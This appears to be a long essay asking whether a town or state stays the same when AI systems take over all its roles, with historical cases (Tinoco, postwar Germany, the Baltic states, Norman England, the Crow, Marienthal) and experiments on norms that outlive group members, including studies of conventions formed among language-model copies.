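Aristotle had asked about the identity of cities because some people refused to honour a fallen tyrant's contracts. Costa Rica raised nearly the same question in the 1920s. Federico Tinoco had seized power there in 1917 and left in 1919, and the next government annulled his dealings with foreign firms. William Howard Taft, a former US president, arbitrated the dispute with Britain. He held in 1923 that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica, because a state continues through changes of government, including unconstitutional ones. (The bank in the case still failed to recover its money from Costa Rica, since it had known that the funds were for Tinoco and his brother.)

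Germany in 1945 was a harder case because it had no new government. On 5 June the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France assumed supreme authority there, including all the powers of the German government, the military command and every state and local authority. They stated that they were not annexing Germany. The jurist Hans Kelsen argued later that year that the German state had nevertheless ceased to exist, because a state needs an independent government and the Allies now governed Germany.

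West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court disagreed on 31 July 1973, when it ruled on Bavaria's request to reject a treaty that put relations between West and East Germany on an equal footing. The judges upheld the treaty, but only on the understanding that the old German state had survived the collapse of 1945 and the occupation. They held that this state still had legal capacity but could not act because it lacked organs of its own. They considered West Germany the same state rather than its successor, although it covered only part of the old territory.

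Ritchie's 2013 formula requires an occupant for every position, so under it a state with no working organs could hardly exist. Hanschmann's baseball team survived without a pitcher, but the state in this case was closer to a team with no players, coach or owner that still had a place in the league. The judges based their ruling on the West German constitution, which was written on the assumption that one German people and one German state authority continued to exist. The ruling kept reunification open as a legal aim and supported the position that East Germans were still German citizens.

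East Germany's leaders came to hold that the old German state was dead and that theirs was a new one. But West Germany had accepted liability for the old state's pre-war foreign debts, and the last related bond payments fell due in October 2010. Someone who bought a German bond in the 1920s could therefore claim to have had the same debtor under four political systems. The example is a limited model for AI taking over people's roles, because many German mayors, teachers and judges soon went back to work under Allied supervision, and the occupiers had said from the start that they would not keep the country.

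The Soviet Union went further in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Its troops occupied the three countries in June 1940, and it annexed them in August after elections that allowed only one list of candidates. Soviet institutions ran their courts, schools, farms and police for the next fifty years, except during a German occupation between 1941 and 1944. The Soviet authorities deported well over a hundred thousand people and many others fled, but most of the population stayed.

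The United States refused to recognize the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and a number of Western governments took a similar position. A few Baltic diplomats therefore kept working for states that had no government at home. Ernst Jaakson had run Estonia's consulate general in New York since 1965 and was still there in 1991, when he became Estonia's ambassador. By then all three countries had declared that they were restoring their old states rather than founding new ones.

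Their main argument was that the annexation had been illegal, and that an illegal act cannot extinguish the victim's rights, just as a stolen painting still belongs to its owner after fifty years. On this doctrine, conquest need not destroy even the state, although Locke thought it was almost the only thing that destroys a society.

Who holds an office is also largely irrelevant under the doctrine. Many judges, teachers and factory managers in Soviet Estonia were Estonians whose parents had been citizens of the republic. Their courts and schools were still not organs of the old state, because they acted under Soviet authority. The same test could apply to a country in which AI holds every office. If a lawful government appointed the AI systems, they would be that state's officials. If a foreign power installed them, the old state might continue without any officials.

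After regaining independence in 1991, Estonia and Latvia restored citizenship to people who had been citizens in 1940 and to their descendants. Most people who had settled there under Soviet rule, and their children, had to apply, which left hundreds of thousands without citizenship. They had worked as engineers, nurses and dockers, some for forty years, but holding those roles had not made them citizens of the restored states. Lithuania, which had far fewer settlers, offered citizenship to almost all permanent residents. It claimed just as firmly to be the same state that had existed before Soviet rule, so that claim doesn't determine who is a citizen.

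Napoleon ended Venice's thousand-year-old republic in 1797, and most Venetians stayed where they were. Nobody now thinks the republic has existed ever since without state organs. The difference from Estonia has nothing to do with how many Venetians or Estonians kept their jobs. It is partly the length of time and partly that European law in 1797 accepted conquest as a way to acquire territory, while by 1940 many states had renounced it.

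### A state without one of its elements

International lawyers usually define a state by the four criteria in the Montevideo Convention of 1933: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. These criteria work better for new states than for existing ones. Somalia, for example, had no effective central government for years after 1991 but remained a member of the United Nations.

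The International Court of Justice considered whether a state can survive losing its territory in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, because rising seas may cover entire island countries. Several governments had asked for a strong presumption that such states would continue. The Court did not go that far. It said in a single sentence that once a state is established, the disappearance of one of its constituent elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". It didn't explain which elements a state can lose, for how long, or what would happen if two disappeared together, as territory and population might if the sea covered the islands and their people had to leave. Advisory opinions are also not binding in themselves.

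In 2023, before the Court addressed the question, Tuvalu amended its constitution to declare that its statehood would continue even if it lost its land. Australia accepted this in a treaty that took effect the following year.

Tuvalu might one day have a people and a government but no territory. If the takeover town were a country, it would still have its people and territory, and only its government would be in doubt. Many international lawyers would probably accept that it had a government, because they look for effective control, and an AI administration might have a great deal of it. Even if they concluded that AI cannot be a government, the Court's sentence would still allow the state to continue. The law of statehood therefore makes it quite hard for an AI takeover to end a state, but it protects the state's legal personality, which could survive after citizens had lost every means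 of influencing the state.

### Continuity for a purpose

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia kept its seat on the UN Security Council as the same member under a new name. When Yugoslavia broke up, Serbia and Montenegro claimed to be its continuation, but the Security Council rejected the claim, and they joined the United Nations as a new member in 2000. Russia had made up a larger part of the Soviet Union than Serbia and Montenegro had of Yugoslavia, and most of the other former Soviet republics supported its claim. But other governments also had strong reasons to avoid a dispute over who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and they had no such reason to accept Belgrade's claim.

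Choices like this serve a practical purpose, as Parfit's rule for the sound system does. The Baltic governments also had a practical reason to claim continuity, because a state that had never lawfully been part of the Soviet Union had good grounds to refuse a share of the Soviet debt.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a legal fiction as a statement that its author knows to be at least partly false, or a false statement that people recognize as useful. Whether it was a fiction to say that Estonia still existed as a state in 1970 depends on what a state is. If a state is a working government over a people and territory, the claim was false but useful, because Estonia had no such government. If a state is a holder of legal rights, the claim was true as long as enough other governments respected Estonia's rights. The second definition avoids the fiction, but it makes a state much less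 than what most Estonians had lost in 1940. Someone who worries about the survival of a civilization is probably worried about that larger loss.

### Destroying a people while its members live

Genocide law is more relevant to that worry because it has to define the destruction of a group. Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, used it to mean an attack on the foundations of a group's life, including its political institutions, language and religion. The Genocide Convention of 1948 is narrower. It requires an intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, and one of five kinds of act: killing members, seriously harming them, imposing conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births, or forcibly transferring children to another group. The drafters voted to leave out cultural genocide.

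The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this wording to Srebrenica. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys there and bused out about 25,000 women, children and elderly people. The judges who tried General Radislav Krstić held in 2001 that genocide means only physical or biological destruction. An attack on a group's culture or social character would not count, even if it aimed to remove everything that made the group distinct.

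The trial judges still convicted Krstić of genocide. They reasoned that, in a patriarchal community, killing the men and expelling everyone else would make the Bosnian Muslims of Srebrenica disappear. In 2004 the Appeals Chamber upheld both the definition and the finding of genocide, but reduced Krstić's conviction to aiding and abetting. It noted that the killings gravely affected the community's ability to have children and so to recover.

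This reasoning relies on social facts more than the definition suggests. Most of the people from Srebrenica were still alive, and some of the women could have had children elsewhere, but their community in Srebrenica could not easily recover. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who dissented in part, went further and argued that the *acts* must be physical or biological but the intended destruction need not be. He found it unconvincing to deny that a group is a target of genocide when someone kills to destroy the intangible characteristics that bind its people together as a social unit.

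German courts had already taken a similar view, holding that the law against genocide protects a group's social existence. Nikola Jorgić led a paramilitary group in the Doboj region of northern Bosnia in 1992 and took part in the arrest, abuse and killing of Muslims, including 22 villagers at Grabska. A court in Düsseldorf convicted him of genocide in 1997. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the genocide conviction in 1999, and the Federal Constitutional Court let it stand in 2000. They held that a perpetrator need not intend to kill off a group's members, so long as he intends to destroy the group as a social unit, with its distinctive character and sense of belonging together.

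Jorgić complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he could not have foreseen such a wide reading. On 12 July 2007 the Court ruled against him. It acknowledged that most scholars preferred the narrow definition, and that the Yugoslavia tribunal and the International Court of Justice had since adopted it. But it found that some authorities had supported the wider one by 1992, and that the German reading was consistent with the wording and essence of the offence. The judges were deciding whether Jorgić had fair warning, not which definition was correct.

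The narrow definition seems to fit poorly with one act on the Convention's list, the forcible transfer of children. The transfer kills nobody, and the children may grow up healthy and have children of their own, but as members of another group. Courts can call this biological destruction because the original group loses its next generation, but it loses that generation only because the children learn a different language, religion and loyalty. On a member-based view, the transfer breaks the chain of recognized successors.

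The German definition is not role-based either. It refers to distinctiveness and a sense of belonging, which a people may keep after losing every court and ministry, as many Estonians did, but could also lose while its offices ran perfectly. The philosopher Claudia Card called a related loss "social death". The tribunal's narrow definition is weak evidence that peoples cannot end through such a loss, because judges who may imprison someone for life have good reason to prefer a definition that is hard to extend to new cases, whatever they think a people is.

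A peaceful AI takeover would not be genocide under either definition, because it would involve none of the five acts and no intent to destroy anyone. If residents gave up their schools and courts one by one because the AI ran them better, there might be no perpetrator, and a criminal court would then have no reason to consider whether the people still existed.

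## Communities whose people stayed while their roles were lost or taken over

Many communities have kept most of their people but lost their positions of authority or their occupations, and three of them left unusually good records. In England after 1066, Normans took over nearly all the top positions. The Crow, a nation of the northern Great Plains, lost the hunting and warfare on which most of their honoured roles depended. In the Austrian village of Marienthal, the factory that employed almost everyone closed.

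### England under new lords

William, Duke of Normandy, defeated King Harold at Hastings in October 1066. Almost twenty years later he ordered a survey of who held land in England, what it was worth, and who had held it before he came. The resulting record, Domesday Book, lets historians measure the takeover almost estate by estate.

*Domesday Book and the transformation of English landed society, 1066–86* (Baxter and Lewis, 2019), an attempt to identify every landholder in Domesday Book, counts about 1,600 English landholders in 1086, who together held roughly 8 per cent of the country's landed wealth. Even this figure depends on a generous definition of "English", which includes anyone who had lived in England under King Edward the Confessor, who died in January 1066. An earlier estimate of their share was about 4 per cent. About 150 people, including King William, controlled nine-tenths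 of the land, and nearly all of them were newcomers.

The English also lost high office. Within about ten years no Englishman was an earl, and Wulfstan of Worcester was the only English bishop left. But the newcomers were few, perhaps 8,000 in a population of between one and a half and two million. The great majority of people were still English and went on farming the same land and speaking the same language.

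The institutions of government also stayed. Garnett (2009), in *The Norman Conquest*, describes how William kept the shires, their subdivisions (called hundreds), the public courts of both, and the writs, or short written orders, that earlier kings had used to instruct their sheriffs. He could hardly have handed thousands of estates to new owners without them, since people learned in the courts who now held what. The Normans denied that the regime had changed, saying that Edward had named William as his heir, that Harold had been a usurper, and that Edward's law was still in force.

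Garnett regards this continuity as a fiction, and argues that the fiction became the basis for a new system of property. If William was the rightful king and every Norman lord held land because William had granted it, then all land must ultimately be held from the king, which had not been so under Edward.

The Normans also changed the positions they took over. Baxter and Lewis found only 26 major lay landholders who got at least half of their land from a single predecessor. The rest had estates put together from pieces of many older ones. Earls, who used to govern several shires at once, lost much of their authority to sheriffs. The number of people listed with land worth less than £1 a year fell from about 34,000 in 1066 to about 3,200 in 1086. Most of these people had not died, but the surveyors now counted them as dependent peasants, presumably because their standing had fallen.

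In the imagined town, AI systems take over 100 roles and leave the roles as they were. Judging by the Norman takeover of England, the roles are unlikely to stay the same. Baxter and Lewis call that takeover a conquest and not a social revolution, but whoever holds all the important posts can also change them, and the Normans began doing so within twenty years.

Within fifty years the Normans had also pulled down and rebuilt every English cathedral, and by the middle of the twelfth century hardly anyone wrote in English. Garnett thinks that an Englishman who left in 1066 and came back in 1100 would not have recognized much of the country.

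People still call the country England partly because the Normans wanted it to be England. William's title was king of the English, and he claimed to have inherited the kingdom, so he needed it to be an English one. Nearly all the people were also still there. But the most important reason in the long run was probably that the conquerors' descendants became English.

*The English and the Normans* (Thomas, 2003) traces how two hostile peoples merged into one over more than a century. The aristocracy eventually counted itself as English, although most of its forefathers had come from the Continent. To stop the English from killing Normans, William's government had fined a district whenever someone found a corpse there and nobody could prove that the dead person was English. *National identity* quotes the royal treasurer, who wrote in the late 1170s that the two peoples had intermarried so much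 that nobody could tell them apart, at least among free men. Officials therefore charged the fine for almost any free man found dead, but not for serfs, because everyone assumed that they were English.

The settlers had also taken up English history by then. In the 1130s Constance fitzGilbert, the wife of a Lincolnshire landowner, had the poet Gaimar write her a history of England in French. Most of its more than 6,000 lines are about the period before the Conquest.

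In 1086, an English nobleman who had lost his land to the Normans could reasonably have said that his country was finished. The later judgment that England had survived came largely from people descended from both the English and the Normans, who had good reason to want a single history. Their motive doesn't make the judgment wrong, but no one could have made it in 1086.

### The Crow after the buffalo

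The Crow hunted bison in what are now Montana and Wyoming, and fought their neighbours, especially the Sioux, for the land the herds lived on. In 1851 the United States recognized more than 30 million acres as theirs. A treaty of 1868 left them about 8 million, and later sales and cessions reduced this to little more than 2 million. By the mid-1880s commercial hunters had almost wiped out the bison, the government had ended war between tribes, and most Crow had settled near a government agency that issued them rations.

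Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, told his life story to a white friend, Frank Linderman, about four years before he died in 1932. He would not continue the story past the 1880s. He explained that the Crow lost heart when the buffalo were gone and never recovered it. "After this nothing happened," he said. Yet he had lived about forty more years, farming, running a store, and travelling repeatedly to Washington to defend what was left of Crow land.

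In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear (2006) asked what it would mean for Plenty Coups's remark to be literally true. He wanted to know whether a way of life could end so completely that, by its own standards, nothing more could happen in it. Lear did not claim to know what Plenty Coups had in mind. The obvious reading is that Plenty Coups was depressed, or was speaking for people who were.

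His main example is the coup-stick. A Crow warrior who planted his stick in the ground during a battle had to hold that spot or die. Warriors also counted coups, recognized feats such as striking an armed enemy without killing him, taking his weapon, or stealing a horse from his camp. A man's standing and his chances of becoming a chief depended on them.

On the reservation, a Crow warrior could still push a stick into the earth. But with no enemy coming and no hunting ground to hold, the gesture wouldn't have been brave or even foolish, because he could no longer succeed or fail at planting a coup-stick. Lear uses a restaurant to explain the difference between failing at an act and being unable to attempt it, in an example that Normale News retells. A customer who orders a buffalo burger and learns that the last buffalo has died can't have what he wants, but he has still placed an order.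 The Crow warrior was more like a customer in a world where there were no restaurants and nobody knew what ordering was, who couldn't even place an order.

Lear thinks this spread through the whole of Crow life. Cooking a meal used to help prepare men for a hunt or a raid, as well as feed them. After the move to the reservation, people still cooked and ate, but no longer to prepare for hunts or raids. In his account, an event is something that counts as happening within a way of life, and nothing people did now counted as happening within the old one.

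There are simpler explanations for Plenty Coups's remark that nothing happened. He may have meant only that the story he wanted to tell was over. Lear told an interviewer for the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective* that he first heard the remark in a talk by the historian William Cronon, who later used it in an essay about how historians decide where a story stops. In the same conversation with Linderman, Plenty Coups also reminded him that he had seen what happened to the Crow when the buffalo went away, which is an odd thing to say if one believes that nothing happened. But a Crow warrior named Two Leggings ended his own life story, told to another collector, in almost the same way, saying that after the last raids they just lived. Two men are not many, but the similarity makes it less likely that the remark came from one old man's low spirits.

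A larger objection concerns what Lear's readers have taken from him. The philosopher Charles Taylor, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, wrote that many of the Crow survive "but their culture is gone". (He added that the issue was not genocide, which is how most courts would see it too.)

The later history of the Crow gives good reason to doubt this. There were fewer than 2,000 Crow in the early twentieth century, and the tribe now has about 14,000 enrolled members. A child still belongs to the mother's clan, and relatives in the father's clan still have a duty to give names and praise achievements in public. A few thousand people speak Crow, although few children now learn it as their first language. Every August families put up hundreds of tipis for the Crow Fair, which began in 1904. The Crow stopped holding their Sun Dance in the 1870s and took it up again in 1941,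 in a form they learned from the Shoshone. The historian Frederick Hoxie's *Parading Through History* (1995) had already described the reservation years as a time when the Crow built a modern nation, with leaders who learned to fight in committees and courtrooms.

Joseph Medicine Crow's experience is particularly hard to reconcile with Lear's argument. While fighting in Germany with the US Army in the Second World War, he wrestled a German soldier and let him live, took the man's weapon, led a small party on a mission, and drove off about fifty horses belonging to SS officers. When he came home and described this, Crow elders recognized that he had done all four deeds a man needed to become a war chief.

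Lear had argued that once warfare between tribes ended, nothing could count as counting coups. Either he was wrong, or the practice had come back in a setting that no Crow of 1885 could have imagined. The second possibility is close to what he meant by radical hope. Metapsychology's *Radical Hope* quotes him defining it as hope for revival "in a form that is not yet intelligible". That possibility also supports a member-based view. Deeds in a European war could count as Crow war deeds because Crow elders were still there to recognize them, and the elders were there because the people had held together for sixty years without the role.

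But Medicine Crow had no successor as war chief, and the men of Plenty Coups's generation had lived most of their adult lives without any of this. It may be reasonable to say both that the Crow survived as a nation and that "nothing happened" as far as what its men had been brought up to do.

### Marienthal after the factory

The textile mill in Marienthal, a village just south-east of Vienna, closed in stages from the summer of 1929 to February 1930. Afterwards, nobody had a job in roughly three-quarters of the village's 478 families. The residents kept their homes, families and votes, and the Austrian state paid most of them a small benefit until their entitlement ran out.

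A team from Vienna studied the village in the winter of 1931–32 and kept a file on every family. Migrant Knowledge (2020) reports that over six months the team also collected the life stories of 62 people, records of meals in 40 families, and sheets on which 80 people recorded how they had spent each hour of a day. The researchers also tried to be useful by handing out clothes and arranging medical help and courses.

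In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel asked whether unemployment makes people rebel or give up, a question socialists of the time argued about. They found that most gave up. The best-known example is the workers' library, where loans fell from 3,240 in 1929 to 1,607 in 1931, even though people had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging for loans. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60 per cent, even though the unemployed could get it cheaply, while those to a paper with more entertainment fell by only 27 per cent.

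Clubs declined too. The athletics club lost about half its members and the local Social Democratic Party about a third. Societies that offered members a financial benefit, such as a cremation society that covered funeral costs, did better. The village park, once a source of pride, became overgrown even though hundreds of people now had time to look after it.

The men found it hard to say what they did all day. One accounted for part of his morning by writing that meanwhile it was getting to be noon. The researchers stood at a window and counted how often 100 people stopped while walking about 300 metres along the main street. Two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, but only about one woman in six did.

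Poverty could account for much of the apathy. In the 100 families the team visited most closely, those it called "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, and those it called apathetic had 19. Food was so short that when a dog disappeared, its owner assumed someone had eaten it. But husbands and wives lived on the same money, so poverty does not easily explain the difference between men and women. Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had a household to run on very little, which filled the day. Most of them nevertheless told the researchers that they would go back to the mill if they could, and not only for the wages.

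Having tasks that others needed done seems to have protected people to some extent. A small count on one street can't show how much, and Lazarsfeld acknowledged serious weaknesses in the study's methods in a later foreword to the American edition. He wrote that the researchers had never explained how they chose their samples and had sorted families into types by intuition. He also thought the effects of idleness were probably the most important part of the study. He compared the Austrian dole with American work relief in the 1930s, which at least gave the unemployed tasks, and suggested that Hitler's movement had gained from taking jobless men into barracks and keeping them busy.

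Jahoda spent much of her later career studying why work matters apart from pay. She argued that a job also gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a share in a common purpose, a social position and regular activity. These are latent functions in Merton's sense, since businesses are not set up to provide them. In the late 1930s she studied a scheme in south Wales in which unemployed miners grew food and made clothes and furniture for one another without wages. It improved their diet and gave them company, but she judged it no substitute for a proper job.

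Aberle and his co-authors thought apathy was one of four conditions that would end a society. Marienthal had a great deal of it, but nobody would say the village ceased to exist. It stopped being a mill community, which is more like a person changing occupation than dying. Its people still married, raised children and helped neighbours with food.

### Takeover and disappearance compared

In all three cases the people outlasted the roles they lost, and most observers now regard the community as the same one. This is some evidence for a member-based view, but it is weaker than it looks, because communities that broke up after losing their roles left fewer records and fewer descendants to insist that the community had survived. None of the three lost all of its roles, either. English peasants still farmed, Crow relatives still named children, and women in Marienthal still ran households. Someone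 with a role-based view could say that these remaining roles preserved the society.

It is hard to say whether a community suffers more when others take over its roles or when those roles disappear. Measured by deaths, the Norman takeover was far worse than the closure of a mill. William's army laid waste to the north of England in 1069–70, and land in Yorkshire had lost two-thirds of its value by 1086. The Crow, whose warrior role disappeared, also suffered from disease, hunger, lost land and schools that punished children for speaking their language, so nobody can attribute their misery to the loss of that role alone.

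The kinds of loss can be compared by what people could still try to do. Garnett mentions Englishmen who became stewards on estates they used to own. That must have been humiliating, but such a man knew exactly what he had lost and could hope that his grandson would regain the estate by marriage or grant. In Marienthal, a twelve-year-old boy wrote that he wanted to be a pilot, a submarine captain, an Indian chief and a mechanic, but was afraid it would be very hard to find a job. He might never become a mechanic, but he could still apply for work as one. A Crow boy in 1890 could not even try to become a warrior, because the role no longer existed.

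The Crow had some roles taken over by outsiders, while other roles disappeared. A white superintendent had taken over much of the governing of the reservation, but a Crow could in principle hold that post, and Robert Yellowtail got it in 1934 after the tribe voted on it. The role of leading raids on the Sioux no longer existed, so nobody could be appointed to it. Takeover does less damage than disappearance in this respect, because a role that still exists can be won back.

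That advantage may not last if the takeover is complete and permanent. Suppose a resident of the takeover town studies law for ten years in the hope of becoming magistrate. In the first decade after the takeover, her neighbours would see this as preparing for office, even if they thought she had no chance. After fifty years in which no one has replaced the AI, they might see it as a hobby, like learning to joust. The office would still exist, but trying for it would have lost its meaning, as using the coup-stick did.

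### Newcomers who marry and newcomers who don't

The Normans needed the English they had conquered to plough their land, and before long to nurse their children and marry their sons. Simmel thought a group holds together partly because it needs its members. That need survived even the Conquest, but it is missing in the takeover town, where the AI systems do not depend on anyone's labour.

After the Norman Conquest, the English and Normans merged through children who had grandparents on both sides. After four or five generations, the people who ran England were partly descended from those who had lost it. Residents governed by an AI magistrate will have no descendants in common with it. AI does start with a better command of the residents' language than the Normans had. William the Conqueror never learned English properly, whereas today's AI systems have learned from an enormous amount of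 human writing and speak the language from the first day. But the English regained a share of power through intermarriage, not because their lords learned to talk to them.

Marienthal's people lived in a country where other people still worked. Austrian taxpayers funded their benefits, Viennese printers produced their newspapers, and some of the younger residents left to look for work elsewhere. If AI took over every role everywhere, people would have nowhere to go for work. But the residents of the takeover town have plenty to eat, so they may fare better than Marienthal's people did.

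The Crow recovered partly by taking on roles unknown to their grandparents, such as soldier in a foreign army, lawyer, schoolteacher and elected tribal chairman. These roles were open to them because the work needed doing and only people could do it. After a complete AI takeover, however, AI systems could fill each new role as soon as it appeared, unless the residents kept some for themselves.

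## Experiments on replaced members and on judgments of sameness

Communities like the Crow suffered several losses at once, so their effects are hard to separate. In a laboratory, researchers can change only the people and keep the task, the pay and the room the same. Psychologists were doing this with small groups by 1961. More recently, other researchers have asked members of the public whether a changed country or university is still the same one, and which jobs should never go to a machine.

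### Traditions that outlive their founders

In a dark room, a small fixed light seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. People can't be sure how far it seems to move, so they rely on one another's estimates. According to *Autokinetic Effect*, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif used this illusion in an experiment to create a social norm, and later studies found that a group would keep an extreme norm even after the person who introduced it had left.

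Jacobs and Campbell (1961) measured how long such a norm could last. Groups of two to four people sat in the dark and called out how far they thought the light had moved. Some of the first members secretly worked for the researchers and said 15 or 16 inches, whereas people judging alone said a little under 4. After every thirty estimates, one member left and a newcomer took the seat. The planted members left first, then whoever had been there longest.

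After the planted members had all been replaced, newcomers who had never met them still gave high estimates, and some of the exaggeration lasted for another four or five replacements. But each newcomer also looked at the light for himself and tended to give a slightly lower estimate than the members before him, until the estimates were back to normal. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that conformity alone can't sustain an arbitrary belief indefinitely, so a tradition that has lasted for centuries probably has some other support.

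Weick and Gilfillan (1971) tested whether a strategy's difficulty affected whether groups kept it as members were replaced. In their game, three players each chose a number without talking, trying to make the numbers add up to a target. The researchers taught the first players one of two strategies that worked equally well, although one was much harder to use. The easy strategy passed down through generations of players, while groups that started with the hard one soon dropped it.

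Many of a civilization's most valuable practices are difficult. Surgery has outlasted generations of surgeons, but it had medical schools, examinations and patients to keep it going, while the players in this game had no such support.

In a later experiment, groups of four earned money by solving anagrams and had to agree on whether to take them from red or blue cards. The blue cards paid more but came with a waiting period, and the length of the wait determined which colour earned more over a session. Every 12 minutes the longest-serving member left and a newcomer joined, for 10 to 15 generations. The groups tended to settle on the more profitable colour, and the older members, acting somewhat like elders, taught it to each newcomer through a mixture of accurate information, invented explanations and pressure.

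A practice can also change as it passes from person to person. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* reports experiments in which people read short stories about imaginary creatures and passed their interpretations down chains of four generations. In one story, the only information was that purple berries are poisonous to creatures called Glerks. New norms emerged along the chains, so information about a danger could become a rule about what Glerks ought to do.

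All these experiments test whether a *practice* survives the replacement of members. They don't show whether the group survives, and they don't favour either a role-based or a member-based view, because their design resembles the succession version of the town. Newcomers entered one at a time, the existing members accepted them, and the seats stayed the same, so the group persisted on both views. The review *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* contrasts this overlapping design with simple chains, in which each person learns from one predecessor and never works alongside them. A defender of a member-based view would be less confident that a simple chain is a group at all.

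### Machines in the chain

The same method can show what happens to a practice that people learn from a machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, had 1,155 people play a game in which they made ten moves through a network and won or lost points on each move. The obvious strategy, taking the best available move every time, earned at most 2,000 points. It was better to accept at least three small losses early on to reach a part of the network where each move could earn 400. Because people dislike losses, the researchers expected few to discover this strategy. A simple learning program found it after about five minutes of training.

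The players formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half of them, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation, and all later players were human. Each player after the first generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous one, without knowing whether they were people or machines. The player chose one of the five to learn from and then played new networks alone.

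One of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the better strategy. Where machines had played in the first generation, 90 per cent of the next generation chose to copy a machine. In 9 of these 15 populations, people still used the strategy in the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine play. It died out in the other 6. The researchers classified populations by their best players, so the strategy could count as preserved even if most of a generation had missed it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the players in each generation could describe the strategy in their own words.

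So a practice that began with machines can become part of what people know and teach, much as the Crow took their revived Sun Dance from the Shoshone. This gives some hope to residents who want their town's offices back, because they might learn from the AI magistrate before they replace it.

That hope depends on whether people can learn what the machine does. In pilot experiments, strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard for people to pass on. Brinkmann and colleagues mention AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a machine skill that people have not learned, and suggest that people may come to rely on machines for such tasks. The strategy in their experiment also persisted because players in every generation had to play the game themselves, and nobody in the takeover town gets that practice.

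Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested groups with no people in them, each made up of 24 copies of the same language model. In each round, two copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. Even so, the groups converged on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 did the same.

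The groups also developed preferences that the individual copies lacked. Even when a model showed no bias between Q and M on its first move, groups of its copies could still mostly settle on M. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have met such games in their training data and reproduced the known outcome. The researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that this is a fair concern but doesn't rule out new group behaviour. The preference for M supports their case, since the standard theory of these games predicts no favourite.

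The membership of these groups was fixed, so the experiment doesn't test replacement. But Esposito's account of algorithms as partners in communication left open what happens when AI systems deal only with one another, and the experiment suggests they can form conventions, at least about letters. Such conventions are much simpler than a legal tradition, but they make it harder to insist that an all-AI court could only repeat human customs.

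Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a letter other than the conventional one. With one model, a minority of 2 per cent of these agents was enough to overturn a weak convention, while with another it took 67 per cent to overturn a strong one. A similar experiment on human groups found a threshold of about 25 per cent. If mixed groups of people and AI systems behaved in the same way, which neither experiment tested, a town could lose some of its customs long before AI held most of its roles.

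None of these experiments covers the case that matters most for the takeover town, in which the people stay but no longer do their work. Researchers could adapt the anagram game to test this by keeping the same four people at the table while a program solved the anagrams and paid them as before. After ten rounds, they would switch the program off and see whether the group still knew which colour to choose, whether its members had anything to teach a newcomer, and whether they were still talking to one another. Marienthal came close to such an experiment, but its people lost their income as well as their work.

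### What people count as the same group

The experiments described so far measured how groups behave. In *Normative judgments and individual essence* (2017), De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues asked people directly whether a changed group was still the same group.

In one story, Bellshore is a small country where most local governments teach people to speak their minds in public, while a few teach them to discriminate against anyone who is different. Over the years some regions change their policies, until most teach discrimination. Other participants read the story in reverse, so that Bellshore improved. Similar pairs of stories described a university, a rock band, a medical conference and a physics paper. The final sample of 234 people, from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the thing described was no longer the same.

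Bellshore kept its people and territory and changed only some of its policies. Participants' agreement that it had lost its identity averaged 5.67 when things got worse and 4.99 when they got better, a difference of about half a standard deviation. People were more willing to say that something had survived if they approved of the change. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards saying that identity had been lost even after an improvement.

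"Not really the same country" is ambiguous, since people say that London isn't the same city any more without meaning that it has ceased to exist. The researchers partly dealt with this by also asking whether the original Bellshore "no longer exists", and the answers to the two questions mostly agreed.

The pattern also depended on people's politics. In a second study, 244 people read about a scouting club that either made Christian lessons compulsory on almost all its trips or dropped them from almost all. They also read about a conference that moved towards either climate change or military technology. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that identity was lost after a liberal change (r = .25), and liberals were more likely to say so after a conservative one (r = -.24). These correlations are modest, but the conservatives and liberals being compared had read the same descriptions.

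A study with 640 people suggests that participants didn't say "it's not the same" just to express disapproval. They read about an invented school in Nazi Germany, the Iserlohn Institute, which taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Some were told that its real essence was academic, and others that it was Nazi. A new rector then dropped either the academic subjects or the Nazi ideology. Those who believed that the institute was essentially Nazi were *more* inclined to say it was no longer the same after it became purely academic (5.46) than after it became purely Nazi (4.04). They can't have been expressing disapproval of the academic subjects. They seem to have had a view about what the institute really was. People usually assume that the essence of a thing is good.

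Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, proposed that people judge whether something persists by its purpose. They borrowed the Iserlohn story and added versions in which the institute stopped teaching and became either an aid organization for Jews or a weapons laboratory. They wrote similar variations for the band, the physics paper and a hedge trimmer. Participants rated whether the original still existed, on a scale where 7 was the firmest yes.

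| Thing that changed | People in the analysis | Average if the purpose was kept | Average if the purpose was lost | Difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 203 | 3.79 | 2.62 | 0.62 |
| Band | 191 | 4.05 | 2.94 | 0.57 |
| Physics paper | 168 | 3.64 | 2.20 | 0.74 |
| Hedge trimmer | 192 | 4.68 | 3.45 | 0.70 |

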